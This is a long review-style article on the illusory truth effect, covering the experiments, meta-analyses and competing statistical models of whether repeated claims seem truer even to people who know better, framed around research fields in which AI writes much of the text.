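# Repetition, Expertise and Belief When AI Writes Much of a Field's Text

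## How repetition changes what people judge to be true

The illusory truth effect is the tendency of people to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. Psychologists first measured it in 1977 and have since found it with trivia, news headlines, rumours, product claims and opinions. It matters wherever people read the same claims repeatedly, including in research communities, whose members see a claim many times across papers, summaries and forum posts. Language models now write a growing share of that text. The size of the effect varies a good deal between experiments, and psychologists who agree on the basic finding still disagree about how far knowledge of a subject protects a reader.

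### The standard experiment

In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked people how certain they were that plausible statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects were true or false. People rated 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. Truth ratings rose for the repeated statements and stayed level for the rest. They rose both for true statements ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and for false ones ("The People's Republic of China was founded in 1947", two years too early).

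Most later experiments have an exposure phase and a test phase. In the exposure phase of *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021), each participant read 64 statements and sorted them by topic, without being asked whether they were true. For some participants, these included the false statement "A galactic year takes 2500 terrestrial years". (A galactic year is the time the Sun takes to circle the centre of the Milky Way, and it lasts more than 200 million years.) In the test phase, each participant rated 32 statements, 16 old ones from the exposure phase and 16 new ones, from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). For other participants, the galactic year statement was one of the new ones. Rotating the statements this way prevents differences in their plausibility from causing a gap between the old and new ratings. The illusory truth effect is the average rating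 of the old statements minus the average rating of the new ones.

The results depend heavily on the choice of statements. Henderson, Simons and Barr first tested 240 statements on 77 people, then kept the 64 true and 64 false ones whose average ratings were closest to the middle of the scale. People who have no idea whether a statement is true can shift their rating in either direction, which makes the experiment sensitive. But it also means that the standard result applies to statements that participants have almost no basis for judging other than repetition.

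### Why a second reading makes a claim seem truer

The most common explanation is processing fluency, which is how easy something feels to read and understand. A sentence is easier to take in the second time. Readers do not attribute that ease to the earlier reading, and they take it as a sign that the sentence is true.

If this is right, anything that makes a sentence easier to read should make it more believable, even without repetition. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reviews experiments on this. In one, people more often accepted statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the text stood out strongly from its background. In another, people found a proverb more convincing when it rhymed. In the most telling experiment, Unkelbach reversed the effect by training participants on statements they already knew to be true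 or false, with the easy-to-read ones always false. Afterwards they tended to treat ease as a mark of falsehood, even when it came from repetition rather than the colour of the text.

People therefore seem to learn the link between ease and truth from experience. They can learn it only if true statements actually feel easier. In the experiments in *Truth feels easy* (712 participants in total), people judged statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false, but showed no such difference for statements whose truth they did not know. The wider evidence on fluency is less consistent. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) describes the effect of repetition as very robust, but the results of other manipulations, such as visual contrast, as mixed.

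A newer explanation, Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory, is that the words of a statement refer to things the reader already knows something about, and the statement seems true to the extent that those things fit together in memory. *The illusory certainty* gives the example of the claim that the California condor is the world's largest bird of prey. A reader may know that California has large birds of prey and that condors are large, so the claim feels right, although the Andean condor is bigger. If "sparrow hawk" replaced "condor", the parts would fit together poorly. According to the theory, repetition can supply some of the same coherence as background knowledge, because each reading strengthens the connections between the parts of the statement.

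The fluency and referential explanations are compatible. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) notes that fluency can result from a coherent network, in which case the referential theory explains where the ease comes from. On a pure fluency account, repetition leaves a feeling that the reader may misread when judging a statement, while on the referential account it changes how the reader's ideas fit together. A recent finding fits the referential account better. *Illusory implications* (2025) reports that incidental exposure to a statement shifts belief in what the statement implies, sometimes upward and sometimes downward, whereas ease of reading alone would be expected to push ratings up.

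### When it is reasonable to trust a familiar claim

Calling the effect an illusion suggests a mistake, and in the laboratory it is one, because the experimenter repeats truths and falsehoods equally often. Outside the laboratory the case is different. Reber and Unkelbach worked it through with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. They considered only statements that a person has met before. The chance that a fluent statement is true is then:

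P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

If repetition makes falsehoods as easy to read as truths, then P(fluent | true) equals P(fluent | false). The two terms cancel in Bayes' rule, so the probability that a fluent statement is true is P(true), the share of truths among the statements the person has met. Anyone who has met more truths than falsehoods will therefore do better than chance by judging familiar statements to be true.

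In the worked example, 90 of 100 familiar statements are true. People accept about 60% of both the true and the false statements, close to the 59% in an earlier experiment with students. They accept 54 of the 90 true statements and reject 4 of the 10 false ones, so they get 58 out of 100 right. If none of the statements were true, they would get 40 right.

The cancellation also shows that the argument depends entirely on the quality of what the person reads, because under that assumption ease doesn't help the reader tell which familiar statements are false. Reber and Unkelbach give two reasons to expect that quality to be high. Speakers mostly say what they believe, and there is only one correct height for the Great Pyramid but any number of wrong ones, so the correct figure should turn up most often unless a particular falsehood has become established. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A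 psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, accept this reasoning but add that relying on ease can mislead people in unreliable surroundings, such as social media, where algorithms keep showing them more of what they have already engaged with.

How much repetition affects belief depends partly on how many of the statements people see are true. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* reports a preregistered experiment with 4,947 participants, in which some saw mostly true statements and others mostly false ones. The effect of repetition was substantially smaller in the mostly false condition. Most participants in that condition showed no illusory truth effect, and some believed a statement less when it was repeated. This suggests that trust in familiar claims is more like a rule people can revise than a fixed reflex.

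### How large the effect is

The broadest estimate comes from Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), who pooled 366 results from 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025, with 31,184 participants, in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They found signs of publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals not to publish weak results. Small studies mostly reported significant positive effects, and few reported the null or negative results that chance alone should produce. To correct for this, they modelled how the reported effect grows as studies become less precise and used the model to estimate the effect in a perfectly precise study. The corrected effect was 0.37 standard deviations (g = 0.37, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), where the standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average.

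An effect of 0.37 standard deviations is modest. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement will be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. The size of the effect in scale points depends on the study. In the experiment by Henderson and colleagues, ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the effect would be half a point on the seven-point scale. In one by Hassan and Barber, people's average ratings of new statements varied less, so the same effect would be a quarter of a point out of six. Someone who had no idea whether the galactic year lasts 2,500 years would come to think it perhaps slightly more likely than not.

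Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) planned a meta-analysis of the same literature but gave it up because about half of 181 studies reported no usable measure of spread, which is needed to calculate a standardised effect. They catalogued the studies instead, in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*. Ye and colleagues filled the gaps with values from studies that did report them. Their corrected average moved only between 0.35 and 0.44 depending on the values they chose, so the missing numbers do not threaten the basic result. The correction for bias is a greater worry because, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, the method loses accuracy when studies differ as much as these do.

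The variances that Ye and colleagues estimated within and between studies imply that true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect of 0.37. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, about one result in five reflects a true effect of zero or below. Known causes of some of this variation include what participants do at the first reading, whether anyone tells them that a statement is false, and the type of material. The average effect was 0.41 for ordinary statements and 0.17 for news headlines. Together, the design features the team examined explained roughly 37% of the variation between studies. A single average is therefore a poor guide to the effect of repetition in any particular setting.

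### More repetitions and longer delays

Ye and colleagues left out studies that showed a statement several times before the test, so their estimate of 0.37 is for the effect of one earlier reading. People encounter claims in circulation far more often than that. Hassan and Barber went furthest in testing the effect of more repetitions. In their second experiment, 57 people read trivia statements and rated how interesting each one was. Some statements appeared once and others 9, 18 or 27 times within a session of about an hour. A week later, the participants rated how true these statements and some new ones were, on a scale from 1 to 6.

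| Earlier showings | Average truth rating (1 to 6) |
|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 |
| 18 | 4.72 |
| 27 | 4.87 |

The first showing added 0.62 points to people's truth ratings, the next eight together added 0.52, and the last eighteen added 0.09. A logarithmic curve, on which each doubling of exposure adds about the same amount, fit the ratings better than a straight line. Hassan and Barber found no statistically significant gain beyond nine showings, although a logarithmic curve has no ceiling, so in principle belief could keep rising.

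The shape of this curve is more certain than its height, because an earlier experiment of theirs with 51 people and up to nine showings produced a similar shape. But the samples were small, all the repeated statements were true, and the effect of a single showing was more than twice the average in the meta-analysis. Hassan and Barber also describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which a newspaper interview repeated one claim about microcredit up to seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them and trust the speaker less, which lowered their belief in the claim.

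The effect also fades over time. Henderson and colleagues analysed data from 567 people and split the test phase into four sessions. Each previously seen statement appeared in only one session, so earlier sessions could not refresh people's memory of it.

| Time since first reading | Repeated | New | Difference (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| 1 day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
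| 1 week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| 1 month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

After a month, about a fifth of the original gap remained, though it was still statistically reliable. Neither a 2010 meta-analysis nor the one by Ye and colleagues had shown such a steady decline when comparing different studies. The month-long study is better evidence on this point because the same people did the same kind of task at every interval. It was also a Registered Report, so the journal accepted the plan before the data came in, and publication bias cannot easily explain the result.

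The decline is evidence against an older idea, that the effect grows as people forget where they read a claim and begin to credit it to a better source. It fits the view that reading a sentence makes it easier to process, and that this ease wears off. Neither experiment tested what happens when someone reads a claim again every few weeks, before the effect of the previous reading has worn off.

### From single judgments to the beliefs of a group

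The evidence catalogued by Henderson and colleagues is narrow. Three quarters of the studies used trivia. More than half tested students, and the published work came from 12 Western countries, nearly half of it from the United States. Most studies held the exposure and test phases in a single session, and 85% showed each statement only once before the test. Only 15 of the 181 studies checked whether participants already knew the answers. Of the studies that tested for an overall effect, 96% reported finding one. Henderson and colleagues thought this rate was too high to reflect everything researchers had tried.

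Unlike the people in these samples, members of a research community hold views on the claims they read, know some of the arguments, and may have spent years on work that depends on the answer. Henderson and colleagues expected their result to apply only to statements that people do not already know to be true or false and that do not touch on dearly held beliefs.

The worry about such communities is belief drift, a change in what a group believes that new evidence does not explain. The experiments do not support estimating this drift by multiplying a small effect per reading by many readings per year. Twenty-seven showings raised ratings by 1.23 points, only about twice the effect of one showing, and without renewal, most of the effect of a single reading was gone within a month. *The truth revisited*, a reanalysis of many data sets, found that in most experiments some people judge repeated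 statements to be less valid than new ones, beyond what chance variation in their answers would produce. Rival claims also circulate, and a field that repeats both a thesis and its denial may push its members in both directions at once.

Rating a statement as true is also different from believing it. Moving a rating by half a point, on a question nobody cares about, has no consequences for the participant. In a research field, beliefs influence which problems people work on, which results they build on and which objections they think worth answering. None of the experiments described here measured whether repetition changes those choices. It might, since even a slight effect could matter if it reached everyone, always pushed in the same direction, and concerned a question on which opinion was evenly divided.

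Claims often spread because someone has confirmed them, so a field whose members come to rate a much-repeated claim as truer has not necessarily drifted. If nine laboratories independently test a result and all report that it holds, a reader will see the claim nine times and should believe it more.

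## The view that repetition sways people who know better

Since 2015, Lisa Fazio, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, and several colleagues have argued that repeating a false claim can increase belief in it even among people who know better. On their view, people treat ease of reading as a sign of truth even when the correct answer is in their memory. Repetition can therefore raise belief in what Fazio, in an interview with FABBS (2020), a federation of scientific societies, called "extreme falsehoods that you definitely should know are false". For decades, most psychologists had assumed that repetition did not affect people who already knew a claim was false. *Is Earth a Perfect Square?* (Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille, 2022) quotes a 2010 meta-analysis which stated that people had to be uncertain about a statement for repetition to affect their judgment, because otherwise they would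 judge it by what they knew.

### Falsehoods that students could correct

The central evidence is *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015). In Experiment 1, 40 students rated 176 statements, some of which they had read earlier, from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). Some of the false statements, such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", contradicted well-known facts. The students then answered questions about the same facts, which let the team sort the false statements by whether each student could give the right answer. These questions measured specific knowledge (whether a student knew that a particular statement was true or false) rather than general knowledge of its subject.

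Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh later repeated the comparison with new students in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*. In their Experiment 3, 35 students followed the usual procedure of rating how interesting the statements were at first reading, and their results were very similar to those of the earlier experiment. Other students rated truth at first reading, and for them the effect on known falsehoods disappeared.

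| Experiment | Falsehoods | New | Repeated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, Experiment 1 | Known | 2.59 | 2.93 | 0.34 |
| Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, Experiment 1 | Not known | 3.92 | 4.13 | 0.21 |
| Brashier and colleagues, Experiment 3 | Known | 2.66 | 2.95 | 0.29 |
| Brashier and colleagues, Experiment 3 | Not known | 3.93 | 4.07 | 0.14 |

Repetition raised belief in known falsehoods at least as much as in unknown ones. But on average, students still rated the known falsehoods as false after seeing them twice, below the scale's midpoint of 3.5. Knowledge made much more difference than repetition. In the 2015 experiment, new falsehoods that students could correct scored 1.33 points lower than new ones they could not, about four times the rise from repetition. The paper's title is accurate only about that small rise, which knowledge did not prevent.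 Knowledge still protected these students well against believing the statements.

Some students may have picked the right answer by luck, but this probably doesn't explain the effect of repetition on falsehoods counted as known. In the experiment by Brashier and colleagues, students chose between the correct answer, the false answer from the statement, and "don't know", and the experimenter asked them not to guess. They chose the correct answer 44% of the time and the false one 8% of the time. If all the false answers were guesses, and guesses were right as often as wrong, then about 8 of every 44 "known" facts were lucky guesses, which is too few to matter much here. The effect was smaller for unknown falsehoods than for known ones, so counting a few unknown ones as known would be unlikely to produce the result.

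Another weakness is that the 2015 study tested people's knowledge after they had rated the statements. Reading "The fastest land animal is the leopard" can lead someone to choose the leopard in a later quiz, so the experiment may have changed which facts counted as known. Fazio (2020) therefore measured knowledge before the experiment. People again rated repeated falsehoods as truer than new ones, even when the statements contradicted what they already knew.

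Neither check shows that the fact came to mind at the moment of judgment. Someone who picks the cheetah over the leopard when asked to choose between them may not think of cheetahs while rating a sentence about leopards. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues call the failure to use stored knowledge "knowledge neglect", whether people never retrieved the fact or retrieved it and were swayed anyway. The outcome is much the same for a busy reader, but prompting people to remember would help only those who hadn't retrieved the fact.

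People may also misjudge what they already knew. *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition* reports four experiments, with 773 participants in total, in which people said whether they had known trivia statements before taking part. They claimed prior knowledge more often for statements they had just read than for new ones, and some gave a source for that knowledge. They even claimed to have already known that a repeated falsehood was false. So a researcher who feels sure of having learned something years ago may have first read it only recently.

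The effect on known falsehoods does not seem to depend on sophisticated reasoning. Vanderbilt University (2020) describes an experiment in which Fazio's team tested 5-year-olds, 10-year-olds and adults on 48 nature facts at preschool, elementary and middle school level, with falsehoods such as "Potatoes grow above ground". All three age groups showed the effect, and prior knowledge did not protect them. Young children are poor at reflecting on their own thinking, so they should not have shown the effect if using repetition as a cue required such reflection. However, Brashier and colleagues cite their own earlier study, in which repeating the leopard statement did not sway older adults. Results from students may therefore overstate the problem for experienced readers.

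### A model in which fluency comes first

Experiment 2 of the 2015 paper addressed how knowledge and fluency combine. Students answered only "true" or "false", and the team compared two models of how they reached an answer. In the fluency-conditional model, people consult what they know only when fluency has not already decided the matter. For a false statement, the chance of answering "true" is then:

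P("true") = F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

- F is the chance that the person relies on fluency and, because the statement reads easily, answers "true".
- K is the chance that the person knows the relevant fact. It comes into play only in the remaining cases, a share of 1 − F, in which the statement did not feel easy or the person discounted the feeling. Knowledge then leads to the correct answer, "false", so it adds nothing to the chance of answering "true".
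- G is the chance of guessing "true" when neither fluency nor knowledge settles the question, which happens in a share (1 − F)(1 − K) of cases.

Suppose, for illustration, that repetition raises F from 0.10 to 0.20, and that people guess "true" half the time. Someone who doesn't know the answer (K = 0) accepts a new falsehood with probability 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55, and a repeated one with probability 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.60. Someone who certainly knows the answer (K = 1) accepts the new falsehood with probability 0.10 and the repeated one with probability 0.20. Knowledge makes mistakes much less frequent, but it can't bring their rate below F, which repetition raises.

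Lacassagne and colleagues report that the fluency-conditional model fitted the 2015 data well and that the rival knowledge-conditional model did not. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges that comparison with refined models and new experiments.

If repetition raises F by the same amount for everyone, the equation also predicts a larger effect on people who know the answer. The chance of answering "true" rises by the increase in F multiplied by 1 − (1 − K)G, which in the example was 10 percentage points for people who know the answer and 5 for those who don't. The rise is smaller for people who don't know because they would often have guessed "true" anyway. The ratings in the table lean in this direction, although the equation concerns yes-or-no answers and not ratings.

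A more direct comparison comes from Experiment 2 by Brashier and colleagues, in which students gave yes-or-no answers about two sets of falsehoods. One set contradicted facts that 58% of people in an earlier sample could recall, and the other contradicted facts that only 1% could recall. Among students who had first rated how interesting the statements were, repetition raised "true" answers from 46% to 56% for the first set and from 55% to 67% for the second. These rises are about equal, so they don't support the equation with a constant change in F, which predicts a larger rise for the better-known set. The model can fit this result if fluency affects the two sets differently, but it then predicts less.

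### Why the effect seems to vanish for absurd claims

The false statements in these experiments, such as the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, were not absurd. In 2018 Pennycook, Cannon and Rand found that repetition had no effect on belief in statements such as "The Earth is a perfect square", which suggested that sufficiently firm knowledge does block the effect. Ye and colleagues also list extremely implausible statements among the cases where repetition has not reliably raised belief.

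Fazio, Rand and Pennycook offered another explanation in 2019. Repetition may raise belief in every statement by the same amount, they argued, but the usual measurements don't detect the rise at the extremes of plausibility. They showed this with a simulation of 100,000 people. Each statement had a fixed plausibility, and each person's impression of it varied randomly around that value, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A person answered "true" whenever the impression was above 0.5. Repetition added the same amount to every impression. If that amount is 0.2, the answers are as follows.

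| Plausibility of the statement | "True" when new | "True" when repeated | Rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (evenly balanced) | 50% | 66% | 16 |
| −0.5 (implausible) | 2.3% | 5.5% | 3.2 |
| −1 (absurd) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3 |

Repetition shifts belief by the same amount in all three rows. For the balanced statement, this changes many people's answers from "false" to "true". For the absurd one, it leaves almost everyone still far from judging it true, so an experiment that records only yes-or-no answers finds almost no effect. Such an experiment also finds little effect for very plausible statements, because nearly everyone already accepts them.

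The rise should therefore be largest for statements that half of people believe, and shrink as belief moves towards either extreme. If repetition worked better on plausible claims, the peak would lie above the halfway point, and if it worked better on implausible claims, below it. To find the peak, the three researchers had 503 people judge 80 statements, spread evenly from those almost nobody believed to those almost everybody believed. Participants had already seen half of the statements when rating them for interest. They called 52% of these repeated statements true, against 48% of the new ones. The rise peaked at statements that 53% of people believed, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 59%.

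This result is consistent with repetition affecting belief in every statement equally, but does not establish it, because the interval also allows a somewhat stronger effect for plausible claims. The analysis also averaged over people, as the researchers acknowledged. When one person in ten accepts a statement, some of the others are presumably unsure about it, and the whole effect could come from them, with no effect on those who know better.

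Lacassagne and colleagues then looked for the hidden effect directly. They took the 16 least plausible statements from the 2019 study, including "Elephants run faster than cheetahs" and "Benjamin Franklin lived 150 years". Each of their 232 participants saw eight of these five times, rating them for interest, and then judged all 16 on a scale from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true). The average was −43.57 for new statements and −41.21 for repeated ones (d = 0.28). Five showings therefore moved ratings by only 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, and people remained almost as certain that the statements were false. Because the experiment changed both the number of showings and the fineness of the scale, the results don't show which change made the effect detectable.

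Individual results also varied widely around the average. Only 53% of participants rated the repeated statements as truer. Another 19% showed no difference, but most of them had little room to rate repeated statements lower, since their ratings averaged −49.7, almost the bottom of the scale. The remaining 28% rated repeated statements as less true. Lacassagne and colleagues found that this group's average reversal differed significantly from zero, but any group selected for negative scores will have a negative average. Some of these people may have taken familiarity as a sign of falsehood, which would make sense when every statement in the experiment was absurd. Others may have answered a little inconsistently.

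The newest test of whether repetition raises belief equally for different kinds of statement concerns conspiracy theories. An earlier study had found an effect of repetition about four times larger for trivia than for conspiracy claims, perhaps because people were on their guard against the conspiracy claims. But participants had also found those claims less plausible from the start, which by itself would shrink the measured effect. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) removed this difference by pairing 36 conspiracy claims with 36 false trivia statements of almost exactly the same initial plausibility. For example, they paired a claim about mind-control devices in vaccines with "A hurricane is a cyclone that occurs over land". Among 296 American adults, one earlier reading raised average ratings on a six-point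 scale from 2.83 to 2.91 for conspiracy claims (d = 0.18) and from 2.80 to 2.95 for trivia (d = 0.26).

Plausibility therefore explained most of the fourfold gap. It is uncertain whether any gap remains. The rise for trivia was still almost twice as large, but the planned test narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.061). Bowes and Fazio calculate that their study had only a 41% chance of detecting a difference that size. People who scored well on a test of overriding a tempting wrong answer were less inclined to believe the statements overall, but repetition affected them as much as anyone else.

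### Claims that contradict a reader's position

People in a research field have positions to defend, which studies using trivia or absurd claims don't take into account. Research on motivated reasoning suggests that readers look for faults in claims that go against their own views, and this might cancel the effect of repetition. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, using two online experiments with 52 and 120 Americans. The main analysis covered only participants who accepted that human activity is changing the climate, 47 in the first experiment and 110 in the second.

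Participants first answered questions about their attitude to climate science, which reminded them of their own views. They then saw claims typical of climate scientists, claims typical of climate sceptics and neutral claims about the weather, for eight seconds each. Fifteen minutes later they rated these claims and new ones on a six-point scale.

| Experiment | Type of claim | New | Repeated | Difference |
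|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientist | 3.57 | 4.32 | 0.75 |
| 1 | Sceptic | 2.88 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| 2 | Scientist | 3.70 | 4.56 | 0.86 |
| 2 | Sceptic | 3.18 | 3.78 | 0.60 |

Reading a sceptical claim once before made it more believable to people who rejected the sceptics' position. The increase was smaller than for scientists' claims, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, the average rating of sceptical claims rose past the midpoint of 3.5, from the "false" side to the "true" side. Among the 36 participants most worried about climate change, whom a standard questionnaire classes as "Alarmed", the average rose from 2.97 to 3.50. Ratings also rose for claims that participants themselves had identified as sceptical, from an estimated 2.46 to 3.14, although that comparison used few ratings.

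The samples were small, and Jiang and colleagues excluded many people, including nearly half of those who completed the first experiment, for looking up answers or failing a check for automated responses. Some of the increases in belief were also improvements, because half of the sceptical claims in Experiment 1 were objectively true. Such claims can suit a sceptic's argument without undermining climate science.

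Endorsing a science is also different from being an expert in it. Someone can be convinced that people are warming the planet and not know whether a particular claim about Antarctic ice is correct. Many participants seem to have been in that position, because they rated new sceptical claims nearer the midpoint than the students had rated falsehoods they could correct. The study therefore shows that a firm general position does not stop repetition from working on particular claims. It did not test climate scientists, and the few older experiments on people who knew a subject well used other topics. But researchers, too, often have a general position on a claim they read without any specific knowledge of it, particularly outside their own narrow area.

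## The view that knowledge comes first

In *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, published in December 2025, the psychologists Anat Shechter and Karl Christoph Klauer revive the older assumption that repetition sways people only when they can't recall the answer. They argue that people search their memory first and judge by ease of reading only if the search fails. They accept that the students in the 2015 experiments gave higher ratings to repeated falsehoods, including ones they could correct in a quiz. But they dispute the explanation and doubt that someone who can correct a falsehood in a quiz will also recognise it when it appears alone.

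### The same reader under two models

Shechter and Klauer defend a version of the knowledge-conditional model, which Fazio, Brashier and colleagues had set up in 2015 as the rival to their own fluency-conditional model. For a false statement, it gives the chance of answering "true" as:

P("true") = (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

As before, K stands for knowledge, F for fluency and G for guessing "true", but here knowledge comes first. Someone who retrieves the fact answers "false" however often they have read the statement, so fluency and guessing matter only in the remaining share of cases, 1 − K.

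Suppose a reader retrieves the fact 90% of the time (K = 0.9) and otherwise guesses "true" 40% of the time (G = 0.4), and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.2.

| Model | "True" when new | "True" when repeated | Rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency-conditional, K = 0.9 | 13.6% | 23.2% | 9.6 |
| Knowledge-conditional, K = 0.9 | 4.6% | 5.2% | 0.6 |
| Either model, K = 0 | 46% | 52% | 6 |

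The last row shows that the models make the same prediction for readers who know nothing. But knowledge increases the effect of repetition from 6 points to 9.6 in the fluency-conditional model and almost removes it in the knowledge-conditional model.

The two models also make the same predictions about true statements. In both, a person rejects a true statement only if they fail to retrieve the fact, don't rely on fluency, and guess "false". The chance of all three is (1 − K)(1 − F)(1 − G), whichever step comes first. With the numbers above, acceptance of a true statement rises from 94.6% to 95.2% in either model, so only falsehoods that people know something about can show which model is right.

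In *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, Oliver Schmidt and Daniel Heck examine the same models and describe their disagreement as one about whether repetition affects how well people tell truths from falsehoods. In the knowledge-conditional model, repetition makes people more willing to answer "true" to every statement, but the gap between how often they accept truths and how often they accept falsehoods stays the same (90 points in the example). In the fluency-conditional model, the gap shrinks from 81 points to 72, so people get worse at telling the two apart.

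### Two faults in the 2015 comparison

Gronau, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, reanalysed the yes-or-no answers of 39 students from the 2015 study. They found the data about 10⁴² to 10⁴³ times more probable under the fluency-conditional model than under the knowledge-conditional model. But such a ratio compares only the two models the analyst chooses, and the version of the knowledge-conditional model they tested had two faults.

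One was that nobody could estimate its parameters. F and G affect the answers only through the combined quantity F + (1 − F)G, which is 0.46 for new statements and 0.52 for repeated ones in the example above. The same values result if people never guess "true" (G = 0) and F rises from 0.46 to 0.52, so the data can't show how much people relied on fluency and how much they guessed. Shechter and Klauer merged guessing and ordinary fluency into one parameter and added another for the boost from repetition. This makes the estimates meaningful, but it doesn't explain why the model had fitted the 2015 data badly, since a model doesn't fit worse just because many different parameter values match the answers equally well.

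The more serious fault was the assumption that people recognise falsehoods as easily as truths. Shechter and Klauer give two reasons to doubt it. A true statement is a better reminder of the fact than a false one because it more closely resembles what is in memory. And someone who does recall the fact must still notice that the false statement conflicts with it. A reader may know that many desert animals sleep during the day and yet miss the error in a sentence saying that they are nocturnal and so sleep at night. Some falsehoods are also easier to recognise than others. Schmidt and Heck point out that people will more easily reject the claim that the Mediterranean is the world's largest ocean than the same claim about the Atlantic.

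If truths are easier to recognise than falsehoods, the knowledge-conditional model can produce a pattern that had seemed to count against it. Suppose K is 0.9 for truths but 0.6 for falsehoods, with the other numbers unchanged. Repetition then raises acceptance of truths from 94.6% to 95.2% and of falsehoods from 18.4% to 20.8%. The gap between truths and falsehoods narrows by about two points, even though knowledge always comes first in the model.

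Schmidt and Heck found that this repaired model fit the 2015 data well. They estimated K at 0.68 for well-known truths and 0.26 for well-known falsehoods, although the 95% confidence interval for the falsehoods runs from 0.05 to 0.48. If 0.26 is roughly right, students usually failed to use what they knew when they encountered a "known" falsehood, so repetition could often sway them.

Shechter and Klauer suggest that the low figure comes from how the 2015 study measured knowledge. The study classed a falsehood as known if at least 60% of people in an earlier sample had answered correctly, so up to 40% might not have. It checked each student's own knowledge by showing the correct and incorrect versions together, which makes the fact easier to recall than when the falsehood appears alone.

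Shechter and Klauer then fitted the repaired models to seven data sets from six earlier papers, including both 2015 experiments. Neither model fit better overall. The fluency-conditional model fit clearly better on the data from children and adults, and the knowledge-conditional model on the 2019 data from statements of widely varying plausibility. Results that psychologists had taken as evidence that fluency comes first were therefore compatible with either order.

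### A test with implausible falsehoods

To separate the models, Shechter and Klauer needed falsehoods that almost everyone would recognise as false. They took pairs of true statements and plausible falsehoods from earlier research and added an implausible falsehood on the same subject to each pair, making 120 sets of three. In Experiment 1, 198 online participants rated 60 statements for interest, then judged those 60 and 60 new ones true or false. Nobody saw more than one statement from the same set.

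Repetition increased "true" answers least for implausible falsehoods (d = 0.17), more for plausible ones (d = 0.25) and most for truths (d = 0.37). This pattern is hard to reconcile with the fluency-conditional model, whose equations imply that repetition removes the same proportion of "false" answers for every kind of statement. If repetition removed a tenth of them, "true" answers would rise by 9.5 percentage points for falsehoods that people reject 95% of the time, but by only 2.5 points for truths that they reject 25% of the time.

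The statistic G² measures the mismatch between a model's predictions and people's answers. If a model is correct, G² should be close to the number of independent constraints the model places on the data. It was 30.0 for the fluency-conditional model, which imposed two constraints, and 0.49 for the knowledge-conditional model, which imposed one. Shechter and Klauer also tried a fluency-conditional model in which repetition could have a weaker effect on the fluency of implausible statements. That version imposed one constraint, like the knowledge-conditional model, but still fitted poorly (G² = 12.9). Extra flexibility therefore does not explain the knowledge-conditional model's better fit in this experiment.

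The result still does not demonstrate that knowledge blocks the effect of repetition. The effect on implausible falsehoods was small but statistically significant. This is consistent with the knowledge-conditional model, because some people will fail to retrieve even an obvious fact. It is also consistent with a theory that neither model represents, in which repetition may shift belief in every statement equally but rarely turn a firm "false" into a "true", as in the simulation by Fazio, Rand and Pennycook.

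Experiment 1 recorded only yes-or-no answers, so it can't rule this out. It counts against the idea that fluency overrides knowledge in a fixed share of cases, which is more specific than the idea that repetition nudges people who know better. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, have since turned the simulation into a formal statistical model, partly because earlier studies had disagreed about whether repetition works equally on plausible and implausible statements. Testing their kind of model directly against the knowledge-conditional model would be more informative than rejecting the fluency-conditional model again.

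As Shechter and Klauer acknowledge, participants who read absurd claims may also guess what the experiment is about and adjust their answers.

### A test with helpful cues

Instead of using absurd claims, Experiment 2 varied how easily people could recall the relevant fact. Shechter and Klauer tested 126 students at the University of Freiburg, who saw a cue before each statement and again alongside it. For "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", the helpful cue was "Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not", while an irrelevant cue might concern the invention of the steam engine. Students told truths from falsehoods far more accurately after helpful cues.

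Repetition had about the same effect after helpful cues as after irrelevant ones, with no statistically significant difference. If knowledge comes first, the helpful cues should have reduced the effect by making recall easier. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that knowledge comes first, because the experiment directly manipulated ease of recall, which is supposed to protect people.

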